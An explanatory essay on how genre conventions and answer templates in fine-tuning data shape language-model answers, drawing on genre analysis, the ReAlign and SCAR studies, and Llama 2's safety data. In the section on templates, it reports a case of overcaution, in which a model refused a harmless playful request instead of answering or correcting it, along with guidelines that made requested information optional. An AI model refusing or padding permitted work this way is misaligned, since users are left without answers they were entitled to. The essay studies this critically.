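# How Genre Conventions in Fine-Tuning Data Shape What a Language Model Treats as a Good Answer

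## Genres, moves and instruction tuning

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to answer requests largely by imitating example answers. Developers gather thousands of requests, pair each with an answer they consider good, and train a model on the pairs. These answers tend to follow set patterns. For example, how-to answers come in numbered steps, and refusals often open with an apology and close by offering something else. Applied linguists use genre analysis to describe such patterns in human writing. They divide a text into parts by function, then ask what purpose the arrangement serves and for whom. The same method can help examine whether a fixed format in training data changes only how an answer looks, or also what it claims and whether the user gets an answer at all.

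### One question, two answers

*Reformatted Alignment* (2024), a paper on rewriting training answers into set formats, includes the question of how many positive three-digit integers less than 500 have at least two digits the same. The original answer, written in plain prose, is that there are 400 numbers from 100 to 499, of which 4 × 9 × 8 = 288 have three different digits, leaving 112.

The researchers then had a language model rewrite this answer to fit a template, which is a fixed sequence of parts required in every answer to one type of task. Their template for maths questions consists of a brief analysis, a list of steps, a second list with a detailed explanation, and finally the result and a conclusion. The rewritten answer has all of these parts and also gives the result 112.

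Under its instructions, the rewriting model could change only the format, "keeping the original meaning and information intact". It kept most of the information but changed more than the layout. The original prose answer uses the first person singular ("I will count"), while the rewritten one opens with "we need to count" and then uses the imperatives "calculate", "count" and "subtract". The rewritten answer also gives the total twice in almost the same words, because the template requires both a result and a conclusion.

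The rewritten answer also leaves out a sentence. The prose answer included the remark "I am assuming that the second digit can be 0", because the problem did not rule it out. The rewritten answer still allows any digit from 0 to 9 in the second and third places, but it doesn't note that allowing 0 in the second place is an assumption. The omission does no harm here, since 101 is clearly a three-digit number and the remark was hardly needed. If the question had been truly ambiguous, the remark would have shown readers where the answer might be wrong.

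### Genre

Linguistics has more precise terms for these changes than "layout". The most used definition of genre comes from John Swales, whose 1990 book *Genre Analysis* did most to establish genre analysis in the teaching of academic and professional English. As the textbook chapter *Genre in Linguistic Traditions* explains, Swales treats a genre, such as the grant proposal, academic lecture or job application letter, as a class of communicative events that share some set of purposes. The purposes belong to a discourse community, which is a network of people with shared goals, ways of communicating with one another, their own vocabulary, and enough experienced members to teach newcomers how things are done. Membership in a genre is a matter of degree, so one grant proposal can be more typical than another.

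Swales also held that the rationale behind a genre "constrains choice of content and style". On this view, genre conventions shape what a writer says as well as how they say it, so form and content are not fully separate. But Swales was describing people who know what a text is for. A model trained on the text's outward pattern may or may not learn its purpose.

Vijay Bhatia extended the approach to professional writing, where researchers have since studied legislative documents, company reports and sales letters. In Bhatia's procedure, the analyst first establishes the situation, reads existing research on the genre, identifies its writers and readers, and collects a corpus. Ideally the analyst also observes the institution at work before turning to grammar and structure, and finally checks the findings with an insider. Bhatia also noticed that experts exploit conventions for private ends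 while staying within the publicly accepted purpose. Partly for such reasons, Swales later stopped treating purpose as the key test of whether a text belongs to a genre. Paltridge (2011), in *Genre and English for Specific Purposes*, reports Swales's revised view that a genre may have several purposes, which may differ for each participant. Similarly, a safety warning in an assistant's answer may serve the user, the company's lawyers, or both, and analysts cannot tell which from the wording alone.

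For Carolyn Miller, a scholar of rhetoric, a genre is a typified response to a recurring situation, and its users are the ones who recognize it. She came to the subject through the failure of the Environmental Impact Statement, which a 1969 act of the United States Congress required federal agencies to write for every major action that would significantly affect the environment. By 1975 there were some 10,000 of these documents, all with the same name and legal function. Readers of every kind complained about them, and by the end of 1977 opponents had filed 938 lawsuits against agencies under the act. In *Genre as Social Action (1984), Revisited 30 Years Later (2014)*, Miller (2014) looks back on her 1984 essay and recalls her conclusion that this "clearly defined class of documents" was not a genre. The documents looked alike and answered a recurring situation, but they had no coherent force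 as action because the scientific, legal and administrative demands on them conflicted.

Her case shows why "template" and "genre" should not be used interchangeably. An authority can impose a template quickly, but a genre has to grow out of use, which is why, as NC State (2014) paraphrases Miller's point, it makes no sense to list exactly three genres, or four, or 40. *Reformatted Alignment* uses a list of 46 task types. Some of them, such as the email, correspond to genres that people already write. For others, the required format may, like the impact statement, be uniform, official, and of doubtful use to its readers.

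### Moves

A move is a stretch of text that does one job within a genre. Swales and Christine Feak call it a "bounded communicative act" with one main objective. The standard illustration is Swales's "Create a Research Space" (CARS) model of how research articles begin. Writers first establish a territory by showing that a topic matters and reviewing earlier work. They then establish a niche in it, usually by pointing to a gap, and occupy the niche by announcing their own study. Each move consists of smaller steps, such as "claiming centrality" or "indicating a gap".

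Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026) label the rhetorical moves in their own introduction to *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, which is a textbook example of the form. They first write that language models now take part in every stage of research, and that earlier work has compared human and machine text by vocabulary and syntax (territory). They then point out that such cues reveal little about how a text makes its case (niche), and propose to compare the sequence of moves instead (occupying the niche).

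Wording is a poor guide to moves because the same phrase can serve different ones. Link, Redmon and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Genre-Based Automatic Feedback on English for Research Publication Purposes*, ran into this problem when they tried to find moves by searching for set phrases such as "important implications". In one sentence, a lack of clarity about climate scepticism has important implications, and the move is to point to a problem that needs research. In another, a study's own findings have important implications for the HIV epidemic, and the move is to advertise a contribution.

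Real authors also don't go through the moves in order. In the 76 published linguistics introductions that Sadallah and colleagues studied, the average was 2.67 of the three moves, and 66% returned to a move they had already left. The researchers then had four language models write introductions to the same papers from the papers' content and cited literature. The models' introductions averaged between 2.93 and 3.00 moves. When the prompt also included Swales's definitions, three of the four models produced all three moves almost every time, and the fourth did so only slightly less often. Returns to an earlier move became rarer in all four models (for Claude Opus 4.8 they fell from 74% of introductions to 51%), even though the instructions allowed moves to recur and appear in any order.

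A description of what writers tend to do had turned into a checklist. Language teachers know this problem from the classroom. *Genre in Linguistic Traditions* cites the complaint that teaching lists of genre features gives students "an imposed rather than a responsive notion of text". The experiment tested only prompting, so training on templated examples may or may not have the same effect, but it does show how little it takes to turn a convention into a rule.

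### Register, style and stance

Some of the changes in the maths answer, such as the switch from "I" to "we", have nothing to do with moves. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad distinguish three ways of looking at a kind of text. Studying register means counting features that occur throughout the text, such as pronouns, questions or verb tenses, and relating their frequency to the situation. For example, "I" and "you" are more common in conversation than in news reports because two people in conversation are talking to each other, while a reporter is addressing nobody in particular. Studying genre means looking at the conventional structure of a complete text, including parts that may occur only once, like the greeting in a letter. Style, in their usage, covers frequent features that reflect the taste of an author or a period rather than serving a function in the situation.

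So the heading "Conclusion" in the rewritten answer is a matter of genre, while the imperatives would be a matter of register if they recurred across many answers. The distinction between the two has always been disputed. Swales, in *Genre and engagement*, attributed the dispute largely to the history of the field, in which register belonged to an early interest in grammar and vocabulary and genre to later work on texts in their settings. The distinction is still useful for training data because a guideline can prescribe moves directly, whereas register comes mostly from the habits of the people or models that wrote the examples.

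The vanished remark about the zero is an example of stance, the attitude a text expresses toward its claims, its subject and its reader. The terms for describing stance come from Ken Hyland's *Stance and engagement* (2005), for which he searched 240 research articles in eight disciplines for words that express it. Hyland distinguishes hedges ("possible", "might", "perhaps"), which hold back full commitment to a claim; boosters ("clearly", "obviously"), which stress certainty; attitude markers ("unfortunately", "remarkable"); and self-mention ("I", "we"). He classes ways of addressing the reader, such as questions and instructions, separately as engagement, but the broader definition of stance used here includes them.

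Hedges were the most common of all, at 14.5 per 1,000 words, ranging from 20.0 in marketing to 8.2 in mechanical engineering. There is no neutral amount of hedging, and a model that hedges like a marketing scholar will sound evasive to an engineer. Besides reporting doubt, hedges leave the reader room to disagree and show courtesy to colleagues. Writers may also express more confidence than they have; one sociologist told Hyland of wanting to sound committed "even when I'm uncertain". A model's "may" and "probably" are therefore not a simple measure of its confidence, because writers of the text it learned from never used those words only to express doubt.

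A second example from *Reformatted Alignment* concerns whether a robotic vacuum can clean both carpets and hard floors. The original answer was the single word "True." The template called for the answer followed by an explanation, and the rewriting model also received search results, one of which stated flatly that such machines lack the power to deep clean. The new answer is a paragraph that ends with "it is important to note" and a caution that the machines "may lack the power" to clean carpets thoroughly. Neither the template nor the search result called for the word "may". It most likely came from the rewriting model's own habits, which means that a training set can take on a stance nobody specified.

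### How a model learns to answer

Language models are trained in stages, and a convention can enter at more than one of them. In pretraining, a model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text from the tokens before it. LLaMA-2-13B, one of the models that *Reformatted Alignment* used, was pretrained on two trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about the world and about every common genre of writing, but only continues text. Given a question about the capital of Peru, a base model may answer it or may continue with more quiz questions, since quiz sheets list one question after another.

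Instruction tuning trains a base model to answer requests. Developers give it requests paired with example answers and adjust its internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to each token of those answers. The training loss measures how far off it still is. The datasets can be tiny compared with pretraining data. No Robots, which skilled human annotators wrote, has 10,000 examples, and Alpaca, which an earlier language model generated, has 52,000. Training treats the correct total, the heading above it, the "we" and the closing pleasantry alike, as tokens to reproduce. If every maths answer in the set ends with a conclusion, the model is trained to write the conclusion as well as the arithmetic.

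Preference training usually follows. People, or a model standing in for them, compare two or more answers to the same request and choose the best one. In the classic version, developers train a reward model to predict those choices and then adjust the assistant toward answers that score well; some newer methods train on the comparisons directly. The model is no longer copying a fixed text at this stage, so its answers can become less like its earlier training examples, or exaggerate their format if the graders happen to like it.

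People generally use "tuned model" to mean the result of all these stages. Comparing a tuned model with its base cannot isolate the effect of a template, because the comparison combines the effects of every stage and of every other feature of the example answers.

### Coding an answer

Coding a text means labelling each part with the move it makes. Jacobson, Pawlowski and Tardy, in *Make Your “Move”*, teach students to do this with emails to a professor about a missed class. They advise students to ask what the writer is doing in each part and to base the labels on verbs. Their shortest example has one sentence between the greeting and the name, "Sorry but I won't be in class today", which makes two moves, apologizing and informing. Informing was the only move that appeared in all four emails they compared, so they labelled it obligatory. Apologies and thanks were common, and a request for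 extra time was optional or rare.

The same can be done with an assistant's answer. Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer, and the reply runs to seven sentences, invented here for the purpose:

| Sentence | Move | Stance toward claim, subject or reader |
|---|---|---|
| Great question! | Praising the question | Attitude marker: "great" |
| Yes, you can freeze cooked rice. | Answering | Flat claim |
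| Cool it within an hour and pack it in sealed portions. | Instructing | Imperative to the reader |
| Bacterial spores can survive cooking and grow in warm rice. | Giving a reason | Flat claim; "can" states an ability here, not a doubt |
| Frozen rice will probably taste best within a month. | Setting a limit | Hedge: "probably" |
| It is important to reheat it until it is steaming hot. | Warning | Instruction, softened into a statement |
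| Would you like some recipes? | Offering more help | Question to the reader |

Another coder might label the warning as one more instruction, and researchers need to measure such disagreements before relying on the labels. Even a rough coding, though, makes it possible to check what each move contributes by deleting one at a time. Without the second sentence, the reply fails at its task. Deleting the first and last sentences removes no information about rice. The warning looks like a routine closing caution, but it might keep somebody from falling ill.

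If a guideline demands a warning in every how-to answer, the writer already has one for the rice question but must make one up for a question about how to fold a napkin. The rule about form then adds a claim to the answer. Conversely, if a guideline allows only an answer and a reason, the writer must cut the advice on reheating rice.

### Surface, or more than surface

Thought experiments about napkins do not show that trained models behave like this, but researchers can test for four effects. The first is on content, meaning which facts, reasons and conditions an answer includes and whether they are right. The second is on expressed uncertainty. Hyland counts hedges as part of stance, but they merit a separate test because researchers can check whether the claims a model hedges are the ones it tends to get wrong. The third is on the rest of stance, including how the answer treats the reader.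 The fourth is on refusal, where the convention could affect both how the model words a refusal and how often it refuses.

Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and skills in pretraining, and tuning mainly teaches it which format to use. If so, a model trained on templated answers should make the same mistakes and refuse the same requests as one trained on plain prose, differing only in surface features such as the number of headings.

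The rival expectation is that genre conventions change more than the surface of an answer. A model has to fill each required part even when it has nothing to put there, and it leaves out material that has no place in the template, as it did with the remark about the zero. Another reason to take this expectation seriously is that GPT-type models write from left to right. Each part of an answer becomes context for the next, so a model that has just written an apology continues from a different context than one that has just written a first step.

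The evidence may support one side on some of the four effects and the other side on the rest. For example, a template might increase refusals without affecting arithmetic. The cleanest test is to train two copies of one base model on the same requests and underlying answers, with the template in only one set, and then give both copies requests that were in neither training set.

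## How fixed answer formats enter the training data

Researchers can make the two training sets for such a test, one with a template and one without, from a single collection of answers. *Reformatted Alignment* did roughly this with a method called ReAlign, which left the requests in five existing datasets alone and rewrote the answers to fit handwritten formats. ReAlign is a good first case because its convention is written down, so anyone can compare it with the finished training examples. In other projects, the convention comes from guidelines for human writers, from the habits of a model whose answers the developers copy, or from a preference for examples that look alike.

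### Rewriting answers to a written format

ReAlign uses a list of 46 task types, each with its own answer format. To choose the format for an answer, it trains a version of LLaMA-2-13B to read a request and name its task type. The training set had 1,395 labelled requests, about 30 per type. On another 143 requests, the classifier named the right type for 112 (78.32%). Each type had only two to eight test requests, too few to show which types the classifier tends to confuse.

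If the classifier mislabels a request, the answer gets the wrong format, and some requests have no single right label. Someone who asks how to apologize to a colleague in writing may want advice, a finished email, or both. The researchers concede that real questions can involve several tasks at once, but the classifier has to choose one.

For five types (recommendations, how-to answers, open questions, fact checks and explanations), the pipeline also runs a Google search and keeps the top five snippets as evidence. GPT-3.5 then receives the request, the original answer, the format and any snippets. It is told to check first whether the format suits the request and to copy the original answer if it doesn't. A user who asked for a single sentence should therefore still get one. GPT-3.5 writes two versions each time, and the pipeline keeps the longer one.

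Filters then catch some of the failures. They keep the old answer if the new one is less than half as long, if only one of the two answers to a programming request contains code, if the new answer to an exam question lacks the correct result, or if the classifier chose "planning" for a request that never mentions a plan. No filter checks for lost caveats, so the remark about the zero could disappear from the maths answer.

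| Dataset | Answers changed | Average length before (tokens) | Average length after (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Platypus (science and logic) | 28.5% | 225 | 207 |
| No Robots (general, human-written) | 15.9% | 212 | 212 |
| Alpaca (general, model-written) | 29.9% | 66 | 72 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 100% | 131 | 328 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 100% | 244 | 375 |

In the three general datasets, most answers kept their old form. The researchers counted an answer as changed only if the words substituted, added or deleted amounted to more than a fifth of the longer version, so a long answer that lost one cautious sentence would count as unchanged. For the two maths datasets, they skipped the check on whether the format suited the request and rewrote every answer, which made the average GSM8K answer two and a half times as long.

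### What the formats ask for

The format for emails has nine numbered items. Some correspond to moves, such as a salutation, an introduction "stating who you are and the reason for writing the email", and a closing remark. Others apply to the whole text, such as the rule to "maintain a polite and respectful tone" and the advice against exclamation marks and emoticons. The ninth item is proofreading, which can't appear in the email itself. The signature should include a "full name, job title, and contact information", which few users will have supplied, so the model has to invent them or leave blanks.

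The format ends by recommending formal business structure "unless you have an established casual rapport with the recipient". In practice, this makes the business email the default for all emails. A model can apply the exception only when it can tell from the request how well the sender and recipient know each other.

The maths format puts the solution before the "detailed explanation". A model writes from left to right, so it finishes the calculation before it explains why the calculation is right. The explanation can help a reader, but it comes too late to help the model find the answer. The brief analysis at the top might help with that.

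The original maths answers also followed conventions. In the GSM8K answer that *Reformatted Alignment* reproduces, each calculation is repeated inside double angle brackets, and the last line is four hash signs followed by the final number. Training on GSM8K before and after rewriting therefore compares two strict formats rather than a template and plain prose.

The researchers judged some tasks, such as stories and poems, unfit for any standard format. Their task list also exempts translation, paraphrase, summaries, role play and advice, but recommendations and how-to answers are rewritten. Advice and recommendations are hard to tell apart, so the classifier's choice between them can decide whether an answer is rewritten.

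"Value judgment" answers are among those to be rewritten, but without a search for evidence. If the format calls for material that the original answer lacks, GPT-3.5 can supply it only from its own training. "Rejecting" is also a task type, for requests that are beyond the model's capacity or that violate "general ethical and legal rules". The paper doesn't print either format, but the researchers released the full set with their code. The classifier receives only the request, so it can assign a request to the refusal genre even if the existing answer was helpful and harmless. GPT-3.5 should then copy the answer unchanged because a refusal format doesn't suit the request, but this depends on GPT-3.5 following its instructions. None of the filters checks whether a helpful answer has become a refusal.

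### Guidelines for human writers

When people write the example answers, guidelines can directly prescribe the steps an answer follows. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of models, describes how annotators produced examples of safe behaviour. They first wrote requests that might provoke a bad answer, combining a risky topic (crime, hateful or harmful activities, or advice that calls for a qualified professional) with a style of attack such as role play, a false premise or deliberate misspelling. They then wrote the answer the model should give.

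Under the guideline, these answers should first deal with immediate safety concerns "if applicable", then explain the potential risks to the user, and finally provide additional information "if possible". In genre analysis, this is a three-move structure in which only the explanation of risks is obligatory. The order is sensible for a request about terrorism, but the same guideline covered medical, financial and legal questions, where a user may have come mainly for the information that the guideline puts last and makes optional.

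More general instructions required answers to be informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless. Annotators had to put harmlessness ahead of informativeness and helpfulness when a request could lead to a problematic response. This rule about content also affects form, because a writer who has to leave out the requested information needs something else to fill the answer.

According to *Llama 2*, the model needed only a few thousand written examples to learn to address safety concerns, explain why a topic might be sensitive and add helpful information, often in more detail than the average annotator. These steps are close to those in the guideline. Meta then stopped collecting written examples for safety and switched to preference training, in which annotators chose the safest of several answers, again following written guidelines. Annotators who compare answers can therefore reinforce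 a convention that the model first learned from the examples.

### Templates that the trained model never sees

Meta also used templates less visibly, through context distillation. Developers put an instruction in front of a request, let the model answer, and then train it on that answer with the instruction removed. The finished model behaves as if the instruction were still there. Some of Meta's instructions were generic ("You are a safe and responsible assistant"). Others contained an answer template for the risk category that an annotator had assigned to the request.

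*Llama 2* prints an example of each for a user who wants a silly guide to convince someone that the moon landing was faked. The template for misinformation has three parts, and comparing them with the two answers gives an unexpected result:

| Part of the template | Answer after a generic instruction | Answer after the template |
|---|---|---|
| Refute the misinformation immediately | Declares that the landing "was not faked" | Never mentions the moon landing |
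| Give evidence, with sources | Gives none; recommends scientific evidence | Gives none; recommends credible sources |
| Invite questions or point to further reading | Offers other help | Invites other questions |

Only the answer that the model wrote without the template contains the refutation. With the template, the model produced a refusal statement, a rationale about its "programming rules", general remarks on checking facts, and a polite close. The template was for correcting misinformation and contained no instruction to refuse. The model apparently already had a strong refusal genre, which the template did not displace. This is a single pair of answers, and the report presents it as a point in the template's favour. Over many requests, templates raised the scores from Meta's safety reward model more than generic instructions did, but a higher safety score doesn't show that an answer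 has the parts the template prescribes.

The developers also noticed that adding an instruction could make an already good answer vaguer, because the model gave the instruction too much weight and fell back on generic concerns. They therefore used context distillation only on requests meant to provoke unsafe behaviour, and kept the new answer only when the reward model scored it above the original. The annotators who labelled the risk, the developers who wrote the template, the model that answered and the reward model that scored the versions all shaped the final example, and a researcher with only the training data could not work out what each contributed.

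### Copying another model

A dataset can also have a uniform format that nobody specified. Developers often train a weaker model on answers from a stronger one, and *Reformatted Alignment* points out that the format and style of such data often follow the stronger model's preferences.

Li, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, measured how uniform these answers are and whether that uniformity matters. For general requests, they used LIMA, a collection of 1,000 requests with human answers that experts had curated for a consistent style. Chat models then wrote two more answers to each request. They produced the "referenced" answer by rewriting the human one while keeping its meaning, and the "direct" answer from the request alone. After removing cases where the rewriting had changed too much, the researchers had 407 LIMA requests with all three kinds of answer.

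One request is about why FIFA opposed instant replay in football. The person who answered it argues that uncertainty is part of the game, that football is global and that play rarely stops, and quotes FIFA's president. GPT-3.5's referenced version keeps these arguments and mainly changes the form, making the prose smoother. Its direct version changes the content too, mentioning instead disruption to the flow of the game, human error and the need to change the rules.

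Li and colleagues treat both kinds of difference as style. The first, linguistic form, covers sentence structure, punctuation, function words and layout. The second, "instructional surprisal", is how unexpected the ideas in an answer are, given the request. When asked about sorting algorithms, GPT-3.5 reliably offers merge sort or quick sort, whereas human answers range from these to odd choices like StoogeSort. Most readers would call that a difference in content, so the finding that a consistent style helps is partly a finding that predictable content helps.

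They measured variation in form mainly by the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words). They measured variation in surprisal by perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the answer a lower probability. The table gives the standard deviation of each measure across a set of answers, so a lower figure means a more uniform set. GPT-4 rated the answers' helpfulness and correctness. The last column shows how often a Llama 3 8B model trained on each set gave better answers than GPT-4, as judged by a larger Llama model and corrected for length.

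| Answers to the LIMA requests | Spread in word variety | Spread in perplexity | Helpfulness / correctness | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 20.49 | 1.53 | 3.86 / 4.14 | 1.93% |
| GPT-3.5, referenced | 18.43 | 1.52 | 3.79 / 4.00 | 3.64% |
| GPT-3.5, direct | 16.06 | 0.64 | 3.91 / 4.16 | 5.67% |
| Llama 2 13B, direct | 14.22 | 0.38 | 3.29 / 3.48 | 6.22% |

Rewriting the human answers raised the win rate by 1.71 points, even though GPT-4 rated the rewritten answers slightly lower. Letting GPT-3.5 choose the content as well added another 2.03 points. On these figures, uniform wording accounts for a little under half of the gain.

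The last row is a reason for caution, because Llama 2 13B's answers had the lowest ratings, yet training on them gave a higher win rate than training on GPT-3.5's direct answers. Perhaps uniformity matters more than quality for general questions, or perhaps a judge from the Llama family is biased toward answers in the style of other Llama models. The coding experiments used a harder test by running the programs. Training on Llama 2 13B's direct answers, which were uniform but often wrong, produced working code on the first try 26.42% of the time. That was about the same as training on human answers (26.56%) and well below training on GPT-3.5's direct answers (31.00%).

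### Selecting for a consistent style

Li and colleagues used this finding to build Style Consistency-Aware Response Ranking (SCAR), which scores each pair of a request and an answer. Developers keep the pairs with the highest scores and leave the answers unchanged. The convention becomes more common because this selection removes answers that depart from it.

To train the ranker, the researchers showed it direct, referenced and human answers to the same requests. For a request x, a preferred answer a and a less preferred answer b, the training loss is

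max(0, α − R(x, a) + R(x, b)).

The loss falls to zero once the preferred answer scores at least α points higher. Direct answers always rank above referenced ones, and referenced ones above human ones. A pair counts only if both answers pass a threshold for helpfulness and correctness, which keeps the ranker from rewarding bad answers just because a model wrote them.

The word "consistency" is therefore a little misleading. The ranker scores each answer separately and doesn't compare the selected answers with one another. They are more alike because they all resemble the writing of the model that supplied the direct answers (GPT-3.5 in the main experiments). The ranker is unlikely to select a clear, correct answer by a person who writes in an unusual way.

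Two models performed better after training on a subset chosen by SCAR than after training on the full dataset. The base model OLMo-7B had a win rate of 3.86% against GPT-4 after training on a full mixture of 320,000 examples. Its win rate was 5.37% with 10,000 examples picked by SCAR, 5.64% with 5,000, and 4.08% with 2,500, which is less than 1% of the data. StarCoder-15.5B, a programming model, scored 37.85 on a combined coding measure after training on all 13,000 examples in its dataset and 40.14 after training on the 2,500 that SCAR ranked highest.

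The general benchmark still depends on a judge that may favor the selected style, but the coding result does not. Smaller datasets may also help for reasons other than style, since selection removes bad examples too. SCAR had little advantage in two further experiments. When GPT-3.5 had written all the coding answers in the pool, SCAR typically improved on other selection methods by only one to three percentage points, as expected if little variation was left to remove. For model-written general data, simply choosing the longest answers worked about as well as SCAR. Li and colleagues explain this by treating length as a marker of style, because one source in the pool consistently produced longer answers.

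### Published rules on style

Some companies also publish rules for the form of answers. OpenAI's main rules are in its Model Spec, which it calls its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the first version included defaults such as "Express uncertainty" and "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", which developers and users could override. In 2025 OpenAI described the section "Use appropriate style" as default guidance on formatting and delivery, covering bullet points, code snippets and voice conversations.

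In September of that year, OpenAI expanded the section's examples of the default personality, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). It also changed the prescribed refusal style to "safe completion", which it expected to make answers near a safety boundary more helpful and transparent. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that on October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, including honesty and care, and dropped most of the detailed style guidance.

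Publishing a rule for a model's answers does not by itself add that rule to the training data. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) says that OpenAI continually updates its systems to bring them closer to the Spec, which could mean new example answers, new instructions for graders, or neither. When the company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026, it changed the system prompt, the text that a developer places ahead of every conversation. Researchers therefore have to rule out the system prompt before attributing a finished chat product's habits to its training data.

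Much of OpenAI's recent work on the form of answers has aimed to remove habits from its models. In February 2026 it changed GPT-5.2 Instant so that answers to how-to questions more reliably began with the most important information. In March it cut unnecessary caveats from the next model, and two weeks later it reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…". An update in May brought fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers. The teasers more likely came from training on what people seemed to prefer than from a guideline that asked for them.

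Deleting a rule also does not change the answers that people and models have already written under it. If developers reuse those answers, or train a new model on an old model's output, the convention can persist after the rule is gone.

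## Coding a training corpus for rhetorical moves

Conventions in training data don't always match a written guideline, as Meta's moon-landing answer showed, and sometimes there is no guideline, so researchers have to find the conventions in the answers themselves. Labelling one reply by hand, like the one about frozen rice, is enough to suggest a pattern. To find out whether thousands of answers share it, researchers need a planned sample, written definitions that two people can apply the same way, and usually a language model to do most of the labelling.

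### Choosing the answers

A random sample consists mostly of the dataset's most common tasks, so it makes sense to draw a fixed number of answers per task type, such as 50 how-to answers, 50 summaries and 50 refusals. The 46 types in *Reformatted Alignment* are a possible starting list. Since that project's classifier often chose the wrong type, a person should confirm the type of each sampled request.

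The researcher should also record who or what wrote each answer. If one model wrote all the how-to answers and people wrote all the emails, a difference between the two genres may be a difference between writers. For a rewritten dataset, the best sample contains the original and rewritten versions of each answer.

### Writing the codebook

A codebook lists the moves, defines each one and gives rules for doubtful cases. The definitions should describe each move's purpose rather than its wording, since a move can recur in entirely different words. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) reports that language models in emotional-support conversations repeated moves from one turn to the next at nearly double the human rate, but standard measures of overlapping words did not detect the repetition.

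For assistant answers, an entry might read: "Warning: alerts the reader to harm or failure that could follow from acting on the answer. Include cautions phrased as facts. Exclude instructions that mention no danger." Under this rule, "It is important to reheat it until it is steaming hot" would count as an instruction, although it is coded as a warning in the earlier table. Either choice is acceptable, but coders have to apply it consistently. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) provides a set of labels for refusals, including apologies, explanatory prefaces and criticism of the request.

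Definitions by purpose still leave hard cases. For *Assessing LLM-assisted genre analysis beyond the English context*, Yu (2025) wrote a codebook for the letters in which Italian chief executives introduce their companies' social responsibility reports. It has eight moves, such as "accomplishment", "strategy" and "objective", plus a label for everything else. The definition of "objective" includes commitments, but the correct label for a sentence about a company's unchanging commitment to its partner banks was "strategy", presumably because the sentence describes what the company already does.

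Labels should describe what a passage does rather than copy the template's headings. A coder who looks for a "conclusion" will find one under every heading with that name, even if the text only repeats the total, as in the rewritten maths answer. "Restating the result" is a better label for that passage.

The codebook must also specify how much text each label covers and whether a sentence can have more than one label. Yu allowed one label per sentence, based on the main clause, because the models she tested handled multiple labels inconsistently. Her rule would label "Since bacteria can grow in warm rice, cool it within an hour" as an instruction and leave the reason unrecorded. In a corpus with many such sentences, reasons would be undercounted.

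### Measuring agreement

Two people then code the same answers separately, without knowing each other's labels or, ideally, where the answers came from. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of sentences to which they gave the same label. This can be misleading for a rare move, because two coders who almost never use a label will agree most of the time whatever they read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

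κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 sentences is a warning, with these invented results:

| | Coder B: warning | Coder B: not a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: warning | 10 | 5 |
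| Coder A: not a warning | 5 | 80 |

Two coders labeled 100 sentences as "warning" or "not a warning" and agreed on 90, so the observed agreement, p_o, was 0.90. Each coder found 15 warnings. By chance, both would say "warning" 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time and "not a warning" 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the time, so the expected chance agreement, p_e, was 0.745. Kappa was therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. If each coder had found 50 warnings and they had still agreed on 90 sentences, p_e would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

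When kappa is low, the coders should read the sentences they disagreed on. In this example, they agreed on only 10 of the 20 sentences that either of them called a warning, so the definition of a warning needs work. After revising it, they should code new answers, since they will remember their discussions of the old ones. They should also keep some answers out of the revisions so that they can be used to test the language model later.

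### Three measures of a corpus

Once the answers have labels, the researcher can calculate how often each move occurs, how often each move comes first, and how varied the sequences of moves are. The usual measure of variety is entropy:

H = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

The sum covers every distinct sequence s, and p(s) is the share of answers that follow it. Entropy is zero if all answers follow one sequence, and it rises as the answers spread more evenly over more sequences. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits.

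Two invented corpora have 80 answers each, and every answer contains the same four moves: answering, giving a reason, giving an example and warning. In the templated corpus, 70 answers follow that order, 5 swap the reason and the example, and 5 put the reason before the answer. The varied corpus has eight orders with 10 answers each, and each move comes first in two of the orders.

For the templated corpus, the shares are 0.875, 0.0625 and 0.0625, so

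H = −(0.875 × log₂ 0.875 + 2 × 0.0625 × log₂ 0.0625) ≈ 0.17 + 0.50 = 0.67 bits.

For the varied corpus, each share is 0.125, so H = 8 × 0.125 × 3 = 3 bits.

| Measure | Templated corpus (invented) | Varied corpus (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that contain a warning | 100% | 100% |
| Answers that open by answering | 94% | 25% |
| Entropy of move sequences | 0.67 bits | 3 bits |

Counting warnings does not distinguish these corpora, but the other two measures do. Entropy is easier to interpret after raising 2 to its power, which gives the number of equally common sequences that would produce the same entropy. That number is about 1.6 for the templated corpus and 8 for the varied one.

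Researchers have to calculate entropy separately for each task type. If a dataset had 46 equally common types, each with its own rigid sequence of moves, its overall entropy would be log₂ 46, or about 5.5 bits, which looks highly varied even though anyone who knew the task type could predict every move. Entropy also rises with the number of labels in the codebook, and small samples tend to underestimate it, so a fair comparison uses the same codebook and equal numbers of answers. Low entropy doesn't prove that anyone imposed a template, because the task itself can favor a fixed order, as when recipes list ingredients before steps.

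Sadallah and colleagues used similar measures on their research introductions. People opened 46% of their introductions with a claim that the topic matters and 32% with earlier research. The models opened 58% to 84% with the claim of importance, depending on the model and prompt, and at most 12% with earlier research. The 76 human introductions had 36 distinct sequences of moves, while the sets written by models had between 8 and 35. By this count, the set with 35, written by Qwen, is almost as varied as the human one, but the count gives a sequence that occurs once the same weight as one that occurs 30 times, whereas entropy accounts for how often each sequence occurs.

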